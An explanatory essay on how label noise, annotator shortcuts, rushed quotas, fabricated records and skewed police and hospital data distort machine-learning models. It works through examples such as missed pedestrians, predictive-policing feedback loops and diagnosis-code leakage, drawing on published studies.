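Neural networks, the models behind most image recognition and today's chatbots, can tolerate a lot of random error. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added randomly labelled images to a set of correctly labelled ones, trained networks on the mixture, and tested them on correctly labelled images.

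With 100 random labels for every correct one, their best network still recognised 91 per cent of handwritten digits. A random label for a digit is right one time in ten, so about 11 of every 101 labels were right, compared with 10.1 if all of them had been random. On a set of small photographs in ten categories, a network exceeded 85 per cent with ten random labels for each correct one. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it exceeded 70 per cent with five. (For ImageNet, an answer counted as right if the correct category was among the network's top five guesses.)

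The networks needed more data as the noise increased. To reach 90 per cent accuracy on the digits, they needed 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and 10,000 when there were fifty. These results fit the squared rule well. Here the share of labels that are not random takes the place of 1 − 2r, and it is 1/11 in the smaller set and 1/51 in the larger. Squaring that share makes the 22,000 labels in the smaller set worth about 182 clean ones, and the 510,000 in the larger set worth about 196.

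Rolnick and colleagues also made some wrong digits more likely than others. The network did about as well as it had with evenly spread errors until the most common wrong digit was nearly as frequent as the right one.

The experiment is milder than a real quota in one respect, because the researchers added wrong labels without removing any correct ones. They found that losing correct labels did more harm than gaining wrong ones. The quota of 800 does no damage because it also raises the number of correct labels, but a quota that reduced that number would be much worse.

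### Few errors, all on the rare cases

Now suppose that 100 of 1,000 images contain a pedestrian. The annotators rush 60 per cent of the labels, and on those they always give the common answer, "no pedestrian". The rest of their labels are right. They therefore mislabel 60 of the 100 images with pedestrians and none of the other 900, so 6 per cent of the labels are wrong, less than half the error rate in the quota set of 800.

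But 60 per cent of the images that contain a pedestrian have the label "no pedestrian", so a model trained to match as many labels as possible does best by answering "no pedestrian" for every such image. A million labels made in the same way would not change this, because the share would still be 60 per cent.

| | Labels matched | Images right |
|---|---|---|
| Model that finds every pedestrian | 940 | 1,000 |
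| Model that always answers "no pedestrian" | 960 | 900 |

A developer who tests both models on held-back labels will therefore choose the one that never finds a pedestrian.

The guarantee for random errors fails here because it needs the chance of error to be below one half. The proportion may vary between images, but it must not pass one half for any kind of image, and for pedestrians it is 60 per cent. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) derives the reason in one line. Let p be the true chance that an image like this one contains a pedestrian, and p̃ the chance that its label says so. With the same error rate r for every image,

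p̃ − ½ = (1 − 2r)(p − ½)

The two sides have the same sign, so the more likely label is also the more likely truth. If annotators' only error is to miss pedestrians, at a rate s, then p̃ = (1 − s)p instead, which can fall below one half even when p is close to 1.

When hurried annotators miss pedestrians, a model trained on their labels would first stop detecting people who are distant or half hidden. Suppose the annotators hurry through 40 per cent of the images and miss every pedestrian in them. A plainly visible pedestrian is still labelled correctly 60 per cent of the time, so the model learns to find it. But a dark shape that turns out to be a pedestrian 80 per cent of the time is labelled "pedestrian" only 48 per cent of the time. Because that is less than half, the model learns to ignore it.

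### Models that learn the annotator

Shortcuts are patterns that predict the label but have little to do with the task. They can come from systematic errors or from the way a particular annotator writes. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied three datasets in which crowd workers wrote questions or sentences. A few workers wrote most of each dataset, and a single person wrote 24 per cent of one of them, OpenBookQA.

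The researchers trained BERT, a language model then among the best available. When they added the writer's identity to each example, its accuracy on OpenBookQA rose from 52.2 to 56.4 per cent. The gains on the other two datasets were under two points, and one was small enough to be due to chance. BERT could also often use the text alone to identify which of the most productive workers had written an example.

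They then tested the model on examples from workers who had written none of its training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy for five groups of these workers was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random sample of the same size. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell in about half of the cases.

Some of these workers might have written harder questions. To check, Geva and colleagues moved 10 to 30 per cent of a productive worker's examples into the training set. Accuracy on the worker's remaining examples rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and in a dataset of common-sense questions. If the questions had only been harder, a few more examples should have made little difference. The change was small in the third dataset, MNLI, which had about 400,000 examples from 380 workers, compared with 5,457 from 84 in OpenBookQA.

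Geva and colleagues don't mention quotas, but someone who has to write a hundred questions a day will probably reuse the same few patterns. A developer who trains a model on those questions and tests it on a random held-out sample of them will overestimate how well it handles questions from another writer. They recommend using different annotators for the training and test sets.

### Mistakes in the test set

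Errors in test labels can also mislead a developer who is choosing between models. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used a program to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets. Five crowd workers reviewed each flagged label that was checked. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3 per cent of labels were wrong on average, ranging from 0.15 per cent for handwritten digits to about 10 per cent for sketches. Most of the errors were systematic.

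About 6 per cent of the labels in ImageNet were wrong, but correcting them hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 models. The ranking changed much more when the researchers scored the models on the mislabelled images alone. NASNet, a large model, fell from first under the original labels to 29th under the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a small model, rose from last to first. The larger models were apparently better at reproducing the annotators' mistakes.

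If corrected images had made up about 9 per cent of the test set instead of 3, ResNet-18 would have beaten the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels. Some commercial datasets probably have error rates that high. But the comparison may have favoured models similar to ResNet-50, because the program flagged images where a ResNet-50's prediction differed from the label, and the corrected label was the one it predicted. Northcutt and colleagues found the same pattern with a different family of models on another dataset, but they didn't establish its cause.

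The true number of errors in ImageNet may be much higher. Experts spent an average of 67 seconds on each image in a sample that the program had not flagged, compared with five seconds for the crowd workers, and found problems with 16 per cent of them. That would put the total near 20 per cent. More than half of the problem images fitted two labels equally well, so a slower annotator would not have avoided every problem.

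### Which answer is better?

Chatbot developers often train on preference labels, which people make by reading two answers and picking the better one. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, compared with a fixed copy of the model. DPO treats every choice as correct, so a reversed label trains the model to give the worse answer.

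Preference training seems more sensitive to random error than Rolnick's image networks. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, cite a 2024 experiment by Gao, Alon and Metzler in which a 10 per cent increase in flipped labels could cut the model's win rate by 30 per cent. (The win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's answer to a rival's.)

Tests don't always reveal this kind of damage. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) describes a method that also uses labels for which of two preferences is stronger. Randomly flipping half of those labels, which removes all their information, made both versions of the method do worse on most measures, but one version's accuracy on familiar data did not fall. The researchers think the noise kept that version from overfitting its training set.

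Real mistakes in preference labels are unlikely to be random. Xu and colleagues note that long answers are more tiring to read and may lead to more errors. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) adds that superficial features such as length and confident wording can influence raters' choices. A rater with 15 minutes to check a long answer may well rely on these features. If most raters prefer a long wrong answer to a short right one, the error rate for such pairs is over half, and the model learns to give long wrong answers. This is an inference, since neither team varied how much time raters had.

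### Cases that nobody recorded

Poor coverage differs from error because the missing cases provide no evidence. Suppose a model is wrong about 4 per cent of street images taken by day and 20 per cent of those taken at night. If recorders took 95 per cent of the images by day, a test sample held back from those images will show an error rate of 4.8 per cent. In a car that does 30 per cent of its driving at night, the model's error rate would be 8.8 per cent.

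If the recorders took no images at night, even the 20 per cent figure is unknown. Two models can agree on every daytime image but disagree on every night one, and testing them on more daytime images won't show which is better at night. The model may still do well at night if people look much the same as they do by day, but the developer has to assume or test this. The robots that Lin and colleagues trained in a few settings did worse in unfamiliar ones, although every demonstration was sound.

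An annotator who skips a hard image can therefore do more harm than one who guesses. If the errors are random, a guess that is right 80 per cent of the time is worth about a third of a clean label, while a skipped image is worth nothing. But if annotators guess the common answer whenever they are unsure, they create the pedestrian problem, and skipping is better.

### Invented records and model-written text

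A person who makes up records has to imagine what a plausible one looks like, and the model then learns partly from the imagination of the fabricator. If P is the true distribution of cases, Q is the distribution of invented ones and f is the share of records that are invented, training fits the model to

(1 − f)P + fQ

Suppose 8 per cent of the pensioners in a survey play video games every day, but an interviewer who invents a quarter of the records never thinks to include such a person. The figure in the data will be 6 per cent, and it will be the same in a larger survey with the same share of invented interviews. Unusual people and unusual combinations of answers are the most underrepresented, because a fabricator who wants to avoid attention will leave them out.

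Crude fabrications may do less harm than plausible ones, because a model learns little about real cases from a record that resembles none of them. When Rolnick and colleagues added images of pure static with random labels to a set of photographs, the network's accuracy did not fall. Randomly labelled photographs from a similar dataset did about half as much harm as mislabelled photographs from the original set.

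Text that a worker copies from a chatbot could do more damage because it is plausible. Researchers have studied *model collapse*, in which generative models trained on their own output stop reflecting the original data accurately. *Context Collapse* (2026), which includes a survey of this research, reports that rare events vanish and the model's behaviour narrows. It cites a theoretical result that as little as 0.1 per cent of model-written data can stop a model from improving as the dataset grows. It also cites critics who consider many of the worst scenarios unrealistic.

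How much a model degrades depends largely on how much human text remains in its training data. Severe collapse occurs when each model trains only on the output of the one before, according to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026). Mathematical work on many kinds of model suggests that mixing in natural data reduces the collapse. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) trained language models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters on mixtures in which up to half of the text was model-written. Modest proportions of model-written text worked, but the safe amount depended heavily on the task.

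The effect also depends on the kind of model-written text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found no decline when models trained once on a mixture of natural text and model-written paraphrases, but model-written textbook-style text did produce patterns like those of model collapse. A paraphrase keeps the content of a human original, while a textbook-style passage depends more on what the model tends to write. An answer that a crowd worker copies from a chatbot is more like the textbook-style passage, because it isn't based on a human original.

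These experiments give a fairly optimistic picture of what happens when workers secretly use chatbots, because the researchers knew which text was model-written and chose how much to include. A developer who pays for human judgements and unknowingly receives a chatbot's cannot control the proportion. One common remedy is to keep all the human originals, but this is hard to do when nobody knows which they are.

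### Undoing errors at a known rate

If a developer knows how often annotators make each kind of mistake, training can allow for it. In the pedestrian example, the error rates form a matrix:

| | Pedestrian present | No pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Label "pedestrian" | 0.4 | 0 |
| Label "no pedestrian" | 0.6 | 1 |

Inverting this matrix recovers the true totals. The 40 labels that say "pedestrian" imply 40 / 0.4 = 100 pedestrians. The same inversion works on the penalty, or loss, that the model receives for each answer during training. Van Rooyen and Williamson build on a formula by Natarajan and colleagues (2013). If a label says y, the corrected loss is

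[(1 − s)L(y) − tL(z)] / (1 − s − t)

L(y) is the model's loss if the true answer is y, and L(z) is its loss if the true answer is z, the other option. The error rate is t for items whose true answer is y and s for items whose true answer is z. With the figures above, the loss for a "pedestrian" label becomes 2.5L(pedestrian) − 1.5L(no pedestrian), and the loss for a "no pedestrian" label doesn't change.

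Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The model that never finds a pedestrian now has a loss of 2.5 on each of the 40 "pedestrian" labels, for a total of 100. The model that finds every pedestrian has a loss of −1.5 on each of those 40 and 1 on each of the 60 mislabelled images, for a total of 0. Each total equals the number of images that model actually gets wrong, so the developer would now choose the model that finds every pedestrian.

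Developers don't always need exact error rates. In this example, a developer who assumed any miss rate above 20 per cent would still rank the two models correctly. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) gives a simpler remedy for errors that depend only on the true answer. Such errors don't change the order in which cases rank by probability, so a model that estimates probabilities only needs a different cut-off. Here it would estimate a probability of 40 per cent for images with a pedestrian and 0 for the rest, so a cut-off of 20 per cent instead of 50 would separate them.

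If s + t = 1, the labels contain no information and the formula divides by zero. The formula becomes unstable near that point, as Khetan and colleagues point out. With error rates of 45 per cent in both directions, it multiplies one loss by 5.5 and subtracts 4.5 times the other, so a few chance mistakes can dominate the result.

The larger problem is finding the error rates. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) notes that most methods require them in advance, and that estimating them usually takes clean labels, repeated labels or further assumptions. Using a single matrix of error rates also means assuming that annotators miss every kind of pedestrian equally often. If they miss half-hidden people more often, the developer needs a separate rate for those people.

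*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of the formula for preference training, called "robust DPO", which assumes that every label has the same chance of being reversed. It gives the usual range as 5 to 20 per cent. Xu and colleagues instead estimate a separate chance for each pair from the length of the answers, how predictable they are to the model, and the gap between their scores from the model.

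Cho and colleagues' method uses the model's own scores during training to judge whether each label is right, reversed or close to a tie. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and test, its win rate against ordinary DPO averaged 60.5 per cent, compared with 55.5 for the next best method. Results varied, and on one test its smallest model won only 42.5 per cent of the time. Because both methods rely partly on what the model has already learned from the same labels, they are unlikely to correct a bias that most raters share, such as a preference for long answers.

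Knowing which labels the worker rushed can also help. In the quota set of 800, weighting each label to reflect its accuracy would raise the set's worth only slightly, from 415 clean labels to about 432. But if 332 of the labels were blind clicks, discarding them would raise the set's worth from about 220 clean labels to 379, close to that of the careful set of 480.

### Reweighting a skewed sample

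A developer can give more weight to records from under-represented groups. Each group's weight is its share of the cases the model will handle, divided by its share of the sample. Suppose a face dataset contains 900 people under 60 and 100 over 60, but 30 per cent of the product's users are over 60. Each older person gets a weight of 0.3 / 0.1 = 3, and each younger person a weight of 0.7 / 0.9, or about 0.78.

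Weighting makes the results depend heavily on a hundred people. A standard measure of effective sample size, the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights, falls from 1,000 people to about 690. The developer also has to know the true shares and assume that the older people in the sample resemble the ones who are missing. If the recorders scanned only older people who were easy to approach, weighting would count those people three times without adding anyone else. If they scanned nobody over 60, the weight would be 0.3 / 0, which is undefined, and the sample would contain no older people to apply it to.

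Weights can also compensate for wrong labels. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (2014) uses them to make training on noisy labels resemble training on clean ones, but this doesn't help with groups that are missing from the data.

### Learning from records with missing diagnoses

Omitted diagnoses in hospital records are a special case of the error matrix. If coders leave out some true diagnoses but never add false ones, every patient with the code for a disease has it, and so do some patients without the code. Suppose coders omit 20 per cent of diabetes cases, regardless of the patient's other conditions. The chance that a patient has the code is then 0.8 times the chance that the patient has diabetes. If a model predicts a 36 per cent chance of the code, dividing by 0.8 gives a 45 per cent chance of the disease.

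To correct for omitted codes, the developer has to know the omission rate and be sure that the recorded codes are true. If doctors had a target for adding diagnoses, some of those codes may be false, and the correction then also needs the rate of false codes.

Correcting a model's predictions with an average omission rate can mislead if coders omit more from complicated charts. Suppose they omit 10 per cent of diabetes cases from simple charts and 30 per cent from complicated ones, and that 40 per cent of patients in each group have the disease. The model would predict the code for 36 per cent of the first group and 28 per cent of the second. Dividing both figures by 0.8, to correct for an average omission rate of 20 per cent, gives 45 and 35 per cent, so patients with complicated charts would wrongly appear less likely to have diabetes. To avoid this, the hospital would have to re-read a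 sample of each kind of chart and estimate the two omission rates separately.

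## Have these distortions been traced into policing and medical models?

Several studies have traced distorted police and hospital records into models. Most start with records that were already distorted, for whatever reason, so they don't cover how quotas distort the records.

### Police records from periods of misconduct

*Predictive policing* software uses past records to forecast where crimes will happen or who will be involved in them. In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) identified thirteen American jurisdictions where police had developed or used such software around the time of an official finding of corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal police practices. In nine of them, records from the period of misconduct were available to train or inform the software. The evidence for the other four was inconclusive.

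Richardson and colleagues chose the thirteen jurisdictions for their misconduct, so nine out of thirteen isn't an estimate of how common the problem is. The overlap also doesn't prove that the software used the bad records. Los Angeles police, for example, recorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012. The error came to light in 2015, after the force had begun working with PredPol, a company that forecast where crimes would happen. No evidence shows whether PredPol's software used those records.

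Richardson and colleagues cite reports that New York police officers planted drugs on innocent people or falsified records to meet quotas for arrests and summonses. In 2015, the city's police hired the company Azavea to forecast crime from historical data. But Azavea wrote in 2019 that it would not use arrests in its forecasts. If it kept to this in New York, the false arrests never entered its software.

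The link from records to model is clearest in Chicago, where police used a computer-generated list ranking people by their risk of involvement in a shooting or homicide. The scores drew on arrests for drugs, violence and illegal weapons. Investigators had found that the force made many unlawful stops, disproportionately of Black residents. Of the city's Black men under 30, 56 per cent had a score. But Richardson and colleagues did not recalculate the scores without the doubtful arrests, so they couldn't say how much those arrests had changed the list. Their account of Chicago also doesn't mention arrest quotas.

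### Three times the stops, three times the crime

Crime counts can distort a model's forecasts even when every record is true. Suppose one stop in ten finds an offence in both area A and area B, but police make 300 stops in A and 100 in B, perhaps because officers can meet a quota more easily in A. The database then contains 30 offences from A and 10 from B. Software that forecasts from counts will rate A three times as risky, although a stop there is no more likely to find an offence.

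If managers divide the next 400 stops in proportion to the forecast, A gets 300 again, and the new data seem to confirm the forecast. If they send every officer to the riskier area, A gets all 400 stops and B disappears from the new data.

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac looked for this effect in Oakland, California. They ran PredPol's published algorithm on the city's drug crime records to find which places it would have flagged for police on each day of 2011. They also used a national health survey to estimate where drug users lived. Drug use appeared to be spread fairly evenly across the city, but police made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. The algorithm would have sent officers back to the areas that already had the most arrests, and would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people.

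One objection was that people don't always take drugs where they live. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that most drug use happens indoors, often in private homes, and that about 65 per cent of the recorded incidents were for possession rather than dealing.

Lum and Isaac first assumed that police would not record more crime in a place just because more of them were sent there. They then added 20 per cent to the crimes recorded wherever the algorithm sent police, because officers under pressure to be productive might look for more arrests. With the extra crimes fed back into the data, the forecasts increasingly concentrated crime in the targeted places. This is the closest the study comes to a quota, but the 20 per cent was an assumption, and nobody had measured how Oakland's officers responded to pressure.

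### Where the feedback leads

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues used a simple model to work out the long-run effect of such feedback. An urn contains a red ball for each crime police have recorded in area A and a black ball for each one in area B. Every day, police draw a ball to decide which area to visit, then put it back. If they find a crime in that area, they add another ball of the same colour.

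When a visit is equally likely to find a crime in either area, the share of visits that go to A settles at a random level that depends on the starting numbers. With 30 red balls and 10 black ones, as in the example of the 400 stops, that share usually settles between about 60 and 87 per cent. The correct share is 50 per cent, but police never learn this because they keep collecting most of their data in A.

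When the areas differ, one of them takes over. Suppose a visit finds a crime 10 per cent of the time in A and 11 per cent of the time in B. If police have already recorded *a* crimes in A and *b* in B, the probability that the next recorded crime comes from A is

10a / (10a + 11b)

For the records to reflect the true crime rates, this probability would have to be 10/21, whatever police had recorded before. Instead, every crime recorded in B makes another visit to B more likely. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets all the visits.

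With such a small difference, if each area started with 100 recorded crimes and police made one visit a day, B's share of the records would take roughly 370 years to reach even 60 per cent, leaving chance aside. It would grow faster if the software gradually stopped counting old records, as PredPol's did. Ensign and colleagues simulated 1,000 days of this faster process for two areas of Oakland. The simulated police ended up going only to the area with more estimated drug use, although its correct share of visits was 56.7 per cent.

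Reports from residents weaken the feedback because they come in whether or not police are nearby. If these reports are accurate and count for half the data, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busier Oakland area about 60 per cent of the visits, which is close to the correct share. The danger is therefore greatest for offences that police mostly discover themselves, such as drug possession. A stop quota would also most affect the records of these offences.

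Ensign and colleagues propose a correction for crimes that police discover: the more often police go to an area, the larger the share of its discovered crimes the department should discard. In the example of the 400 stops, three-quarters took place in A, so the department would discard three-quarters of A's 30 offences and a quarter of B's 10, leaving an average of 7.5 in each area. But this works only if the offences are real. If officers in A had invented another 10 to meet a quota, A would be left with an average of 10 and still look worse than B.

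*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which used crime records from Baltimore, raises the possibility that the bias could change direction over longer periods if recorded crime surged for several days in neighbourhoods with a different racial majority.

### Forecasts based on victims' reports

PredPol defended its software by saying it didn't use the records most open to police bias. According to Richardson and colleagues, the company said it excluded drug offences and traffic tickets and relied mainly on the type, place and time of crimes that victims had reported. A quota for stops would have little effect on the number of burglaries that victims report.

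Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, tested forecasts of this kind for burglary, car theft and theft from cars in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Each day, a random draw decided whether officers received a map of 20 small target areas chosen by an algorithm or one chosen by a human analyst. The ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the analysts' days. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's target areas as in the analysts', but those areas also had more crime, and arrests per crime were no higher.

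PredPol's founders conducted this research, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. The random assignment makes it a strong test of whether the algorithm led to more biased arrests than the analysts did, but it can't show whether both sent police to the wrong places. Brantingham and colleagues also cautioned that "pessimism may be warranted" about forecasts based on arrests or on crimes that police have discretion over. A Pittsburgh trial, *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), avoided such data for this reason and forecast violent crimes with victims instead.

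In HRDAG's FAQs, Lum replied that victims' reports can also be biased, because some communities report more of the crime they experience than others. Research reviewed in *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) found that people are more willing to report crimes if they see the police as just and legitimate. If residents of one area report 60 per cent of burglaries and those of another report 40 per cent, the second will appear to have a third less burglary even if the true rates are the same.

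*Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) points out that police must then decide whether to record what they are told. Targets can influence this decision too. Richardson and colleagues describe New York commanders who went to crime scenes to persuade victims not to file complaints, because headquarters wanted serious crime to fall. Leaving stops and arrests out of a model's data protects it from the effects of quotas for those, but not from the effects of a target for reducing recorded crime.

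Evidence of what commercial systems predicted is rare. In *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), The Markup analysed 5.9 million predictions that PredPol had made for 38 police agencies and concluded that the software perpetuated bias. PredPol criticised The Markup for relying on reports "found on the internet", but didn't dispute that the predictions were authentic. Unlike the Oakland simulation, the analysis covers real predictions, but it doesn't connect them to a quota.

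PredPol changed its name to Geolitica in 2021. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023) reported that the company would close at the end of that year and that SoundThinking, another police technology firm, had hired its engineers. Predictive policing has continued in other forms. A September 2026 post on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page relays a 404 Media report that the US Border Patrol analyses Americans' financial activity and other data to find drivers for local police to pull over. Financial records don't depend on how many stops an officer makes, but the resulting stops will create new police records. *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (July 2026), from the think tank R Street Institute, argues that forecasting still holds promise if police add safeguards and confirm that their tools work.

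### Fair only to the people police stopped

Developers sometimes try to correct a biased model by equalizing its error rates across racial groups. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) shows that this can fail if police were more willing to stop people from one group than from another.

A hypothetical city has 1,000 innocent white people and 1,000 innocent Black people, and 100 in each group look suspicious. Police stop only the 100 suspicious-looking white people but all 1,000 Black people. A developer trains a model on these stops and adjusts it to flag 10 per cent of the innocent people stopped in each group. It flags the 10 most suspicious-looking white people and all 100 suspicious-looking Black people. The model appears fair on the stop data, but across the city it flags 1 per cent of innocent white people and 10 per cent of innocent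 Black people.

Kallus and Zhou looked for a gap of this kind in New York. They used the city's stop records to train a model that predicted whether someone suspected of carrying a weapon had one, then adjusted it so that it wrongly targeted 11 per cent of innocent people in every racial group. To estimate its effect on the whole city, they gave more weight to stops from precincts and racial groups under-represented in the data. The estimate for white people stayed at 11 per cent but rose to 14 per cent for Black people, 15 per cent for Black Hispanic people and 20 per cent for white Hispanic people.

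These figures are rough because the weighting assumes that, within each precinct and racial group, the people police stopped resembled the people they didn't stop, even in how suspicious they looked. This is unlikely, since police presumably stopped many of them for looking suspicious.

The study nevertheless comes close to covering the whole chain. New York's stop records include years when, according to the *Floyd* ruling, pressure for numbers led to unjustified stops, and Kallus and Zhou show how a model trained on such records can treat people unfairly. If a quota makes officers stop more people from one group on weak grounds, it creates the kind of imbalance in the example. But Kallus and Zhou had no records from officers free of this pressure, so they couldn't show how much of the unfairness a quota caused. They also built the model for research, and police did not use it. *Algorithmic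 Fairness Datasets* (2022) lists four other fairness studies that used the city's stop records, so any effect of the pressure may have reached those too.

### Two hospitals with different codes for similar patients

Medical models often use diagnosis codes both as inputs and as the outcome to predict. If hospitals code differently, a model trained at one may make errors on records from another. Between 2018 and 2022, a children's hospital at Stanford, in California, was much more likely than one in Toronto to record codes for seven conditions that doctors can identify from laboratory tests. The odds of a code were 2.2 times as high at Stanford for neutropenia, a shortage of certain white blood cells, and 18.4 times as high for hyperkalaemia, or too much potassium in the blood. If 1 per cent of Toronto's patients had the hyperkalaemia code, about 16 per cent of Stanford's would.

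The two hospitals' laboratory results differed much less than their codes did, so differences between the patients can't explain the gap in the codes. Both hospitals also failed to code many cases. On average across these two hospitals and Stanford's hospital for adults, only about a fifth of patients with an abnormal result had the matching code, while few patients with normal results had it.

A model trained at Stanford might learn that a patient without the hyperkalaemia code probably has normal potassium. In Toronto, the missing code would be much weaker evidence of this, so the model could underestimate the danger to some patients. But nobody trained such a model for this comparison, and the difference between Stanford and Toronto can't be attributed to a quota, because Canadian and American hospitals code diagnoses differently and the Stanford hospital also ordered more laboratory tests.

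### Codes that arrive after the patient has died

Timing can also make a model look better than it is. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (2025), Ramadan, Liu and colleagues trained models to predict which patients would die during a hospital stay, using only the diagnosis codes from that stay. The data covered 180,640 patients at an American hospital. If one patient who died and one who survived were picked at random, the models gave the higher risk to the one who died about 97 per cent of the time.

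The models did so well because hospitals finalise these codes after the patient has left or died. The most useful codes included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care, which a doctor trying to predict a death days in advance would not yet have. Ramadan and colleagues also reviewed 92 published models that used the same family of databases to predict events during a hospital stay, and found that 37 used codes from that stay. Such a model could perform very well in a published test but be of little use on a ward.

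Kaiser Permanente's doctors added thousands of diagnoses to the records of visits from more than a year earlier. If a developer treated those diagnoses as known at the time of the visit, a model could appear to predict a disease that a doctor had not yet recorded. This problem can arise without a quota, but a quota could make it worse.

One of Ramadan and colleagues' models also relied on a code for a minor injury to the surface of the eye. They suggest that doctors record such details mainly when a patient is stable, so the code indicates a low risk of death. If a chart quota led hurried coders to leave out minor diagnoses, as coders in Calgary may have done, the model might rate the patients affected as more likely to die. This is an inference, since Ramadan and colleagues didn't study how fast the coders worked.

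### Following a quota to a prediction

None of these studies, in policing or medicine, traces the effects of a known quota through to a model's output. Kaiser's records could support such a study because they show when doctors added each diagnosis. Researchers could train one model on the records from before the additions and another on the records from after, then compare the two models' predictions for the same patients.

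Doctors also correct records for good reasons, so the researchers would need a comparison group. Kaiser's campaign to add cachexia diagnoses ran in Northern but not Southern California. If the additions changed predictions about thin patients much more in the north than in the south, ordinary corrections probably wouldn't explain the difference. The researchers would still have to separate the effect of the performance goals from the effect of the software that suggested the diagnoses, perhaps by comparing clinics that used the same software but had different goals.

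## Can the distortion be detected afterwards?

Distortion shows most clearly when the data can be compared with a separate record of the same events, as it was for Irish breath tests and Connecticut tickets. Most training data has no such record, so an investigator has to look for traces in the data itself. Time stamps can reveal work done too fast, and codes for individual gatherers make it possible to compare one gatherer with another. If the dataset's makers kept neither, the investigator has only the answers to examine.

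### Work that is too fast

An annotator who labels 1,000 images in ten minutes has spent 0.6 seconds on each and can't have looked at them properly. Survey researchers make a similar check, based on how fast a person can read aloud. Olbrich (2024), in *Essays on deliberate errors in surveys*, applied a limit of four words a second to a German panel survey. By that standard, two questions totalling 133 words should take at least 33 seconds, but in about 30 per cent of face-to-face interviews they took less.

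Speed rules miss a lot of bad work. Olbrich describes a British study in which Kelley (2020) checked more than 10,000 questions against recordings and found major departures from the wording in 13 per cent. The four-word limit classified 87.1 per cent of the questions correctly, but flagging none of them would have been about as accurate. The limit caught 46.9 per cent of the departures, and these figures imply that about half of its flags were false alarms.

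The German survey later began to record face-to-face interviews, but only if the respondent agreed, so interviewers knew when they were being recorded. In the first year, interviewers exceeded the speed limit on the two questions in only about 2.5 per cent of recorded interviews, while the share stayed high in unrecorded interviews. People who agree to a recording may be easier to interview, so Olbrich followed respondents who had the same interviewer for four years. Among them, recording increased the time spent on the two questions by about 30 per cent, or 15 seconds. A check that gatherers know about therefore measures their better work and may understate the error rate in the rest of the data.

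Bursts of work and counts near a target are weaker signs of distortion. Kaiser's doctors added far more diagnoses in December than in January, and a rise like that helps an auditor decide which records to read first. But a burst may only mean that somebody uploaded the work all at once.

Counts can also bunch at a target. If 40 of 100 annotators finish the day with between 800 and 809 labels and only two with between 790 and 799, a quota of 800 has almost certainly affected when they stop. Honest annotators could produce the same pattern by continuing to work until they reached 800. An auditor could check whether the last 20 labels before the target are less accurate than earlier ones.

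### When speed predicts quality

Heim, Seitel and colleagues (2016), in *Clickstream analysis for crowd-based object segmentation with confidence*, asked crowd workers to outline objects in images and recorded their clicks and mouse movements. They measured the quality of each outline by its overlap with a reference outline:

DSC = 2|U ∩ V| / (|U| + |V|)

U is the area inside the worker's outline and V the area inside the reference. The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. A program then learned to predict the score from features such as mouse speed, zooming, corrections and time per click. In tests on 29,000 outlines, its predictions were highly accurate, even for kinds of object missing from its training data. Heim and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which annotation time and the number of points in the outline predicted quality well.

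*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, from May 2026, found no such link. Three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under nine, and kappa, a measure of agreement, fell from 0.92 to 0.60. But the students sped up most while agreement was still stable, and agreement dropped most sharply after their speed had levelled off. They also took about as long on tweets they agreed on as on those they disagreed on.

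This may be because a careful outline needs more clicks than a careless one, whereas a sentiment label takes one click however much thought goes into it. The sentiment study also had no reference labels, so it could show only that speed was unrelated to agreement, not to accuracy.

Two other patterns in the time stamps did go with lower agreement. Two of the students increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, which suggests that they had stopped thinking about each tweet. The other pattern was the time between labels. Kappa was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within a minute, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. The students couldn't see one another's labels, but when they labelled a tweet within a minute of one another they may have been sitting together and talking, which would raise agreement without necessarily making the labels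 more accurate.

### Comparing gatherers with one another

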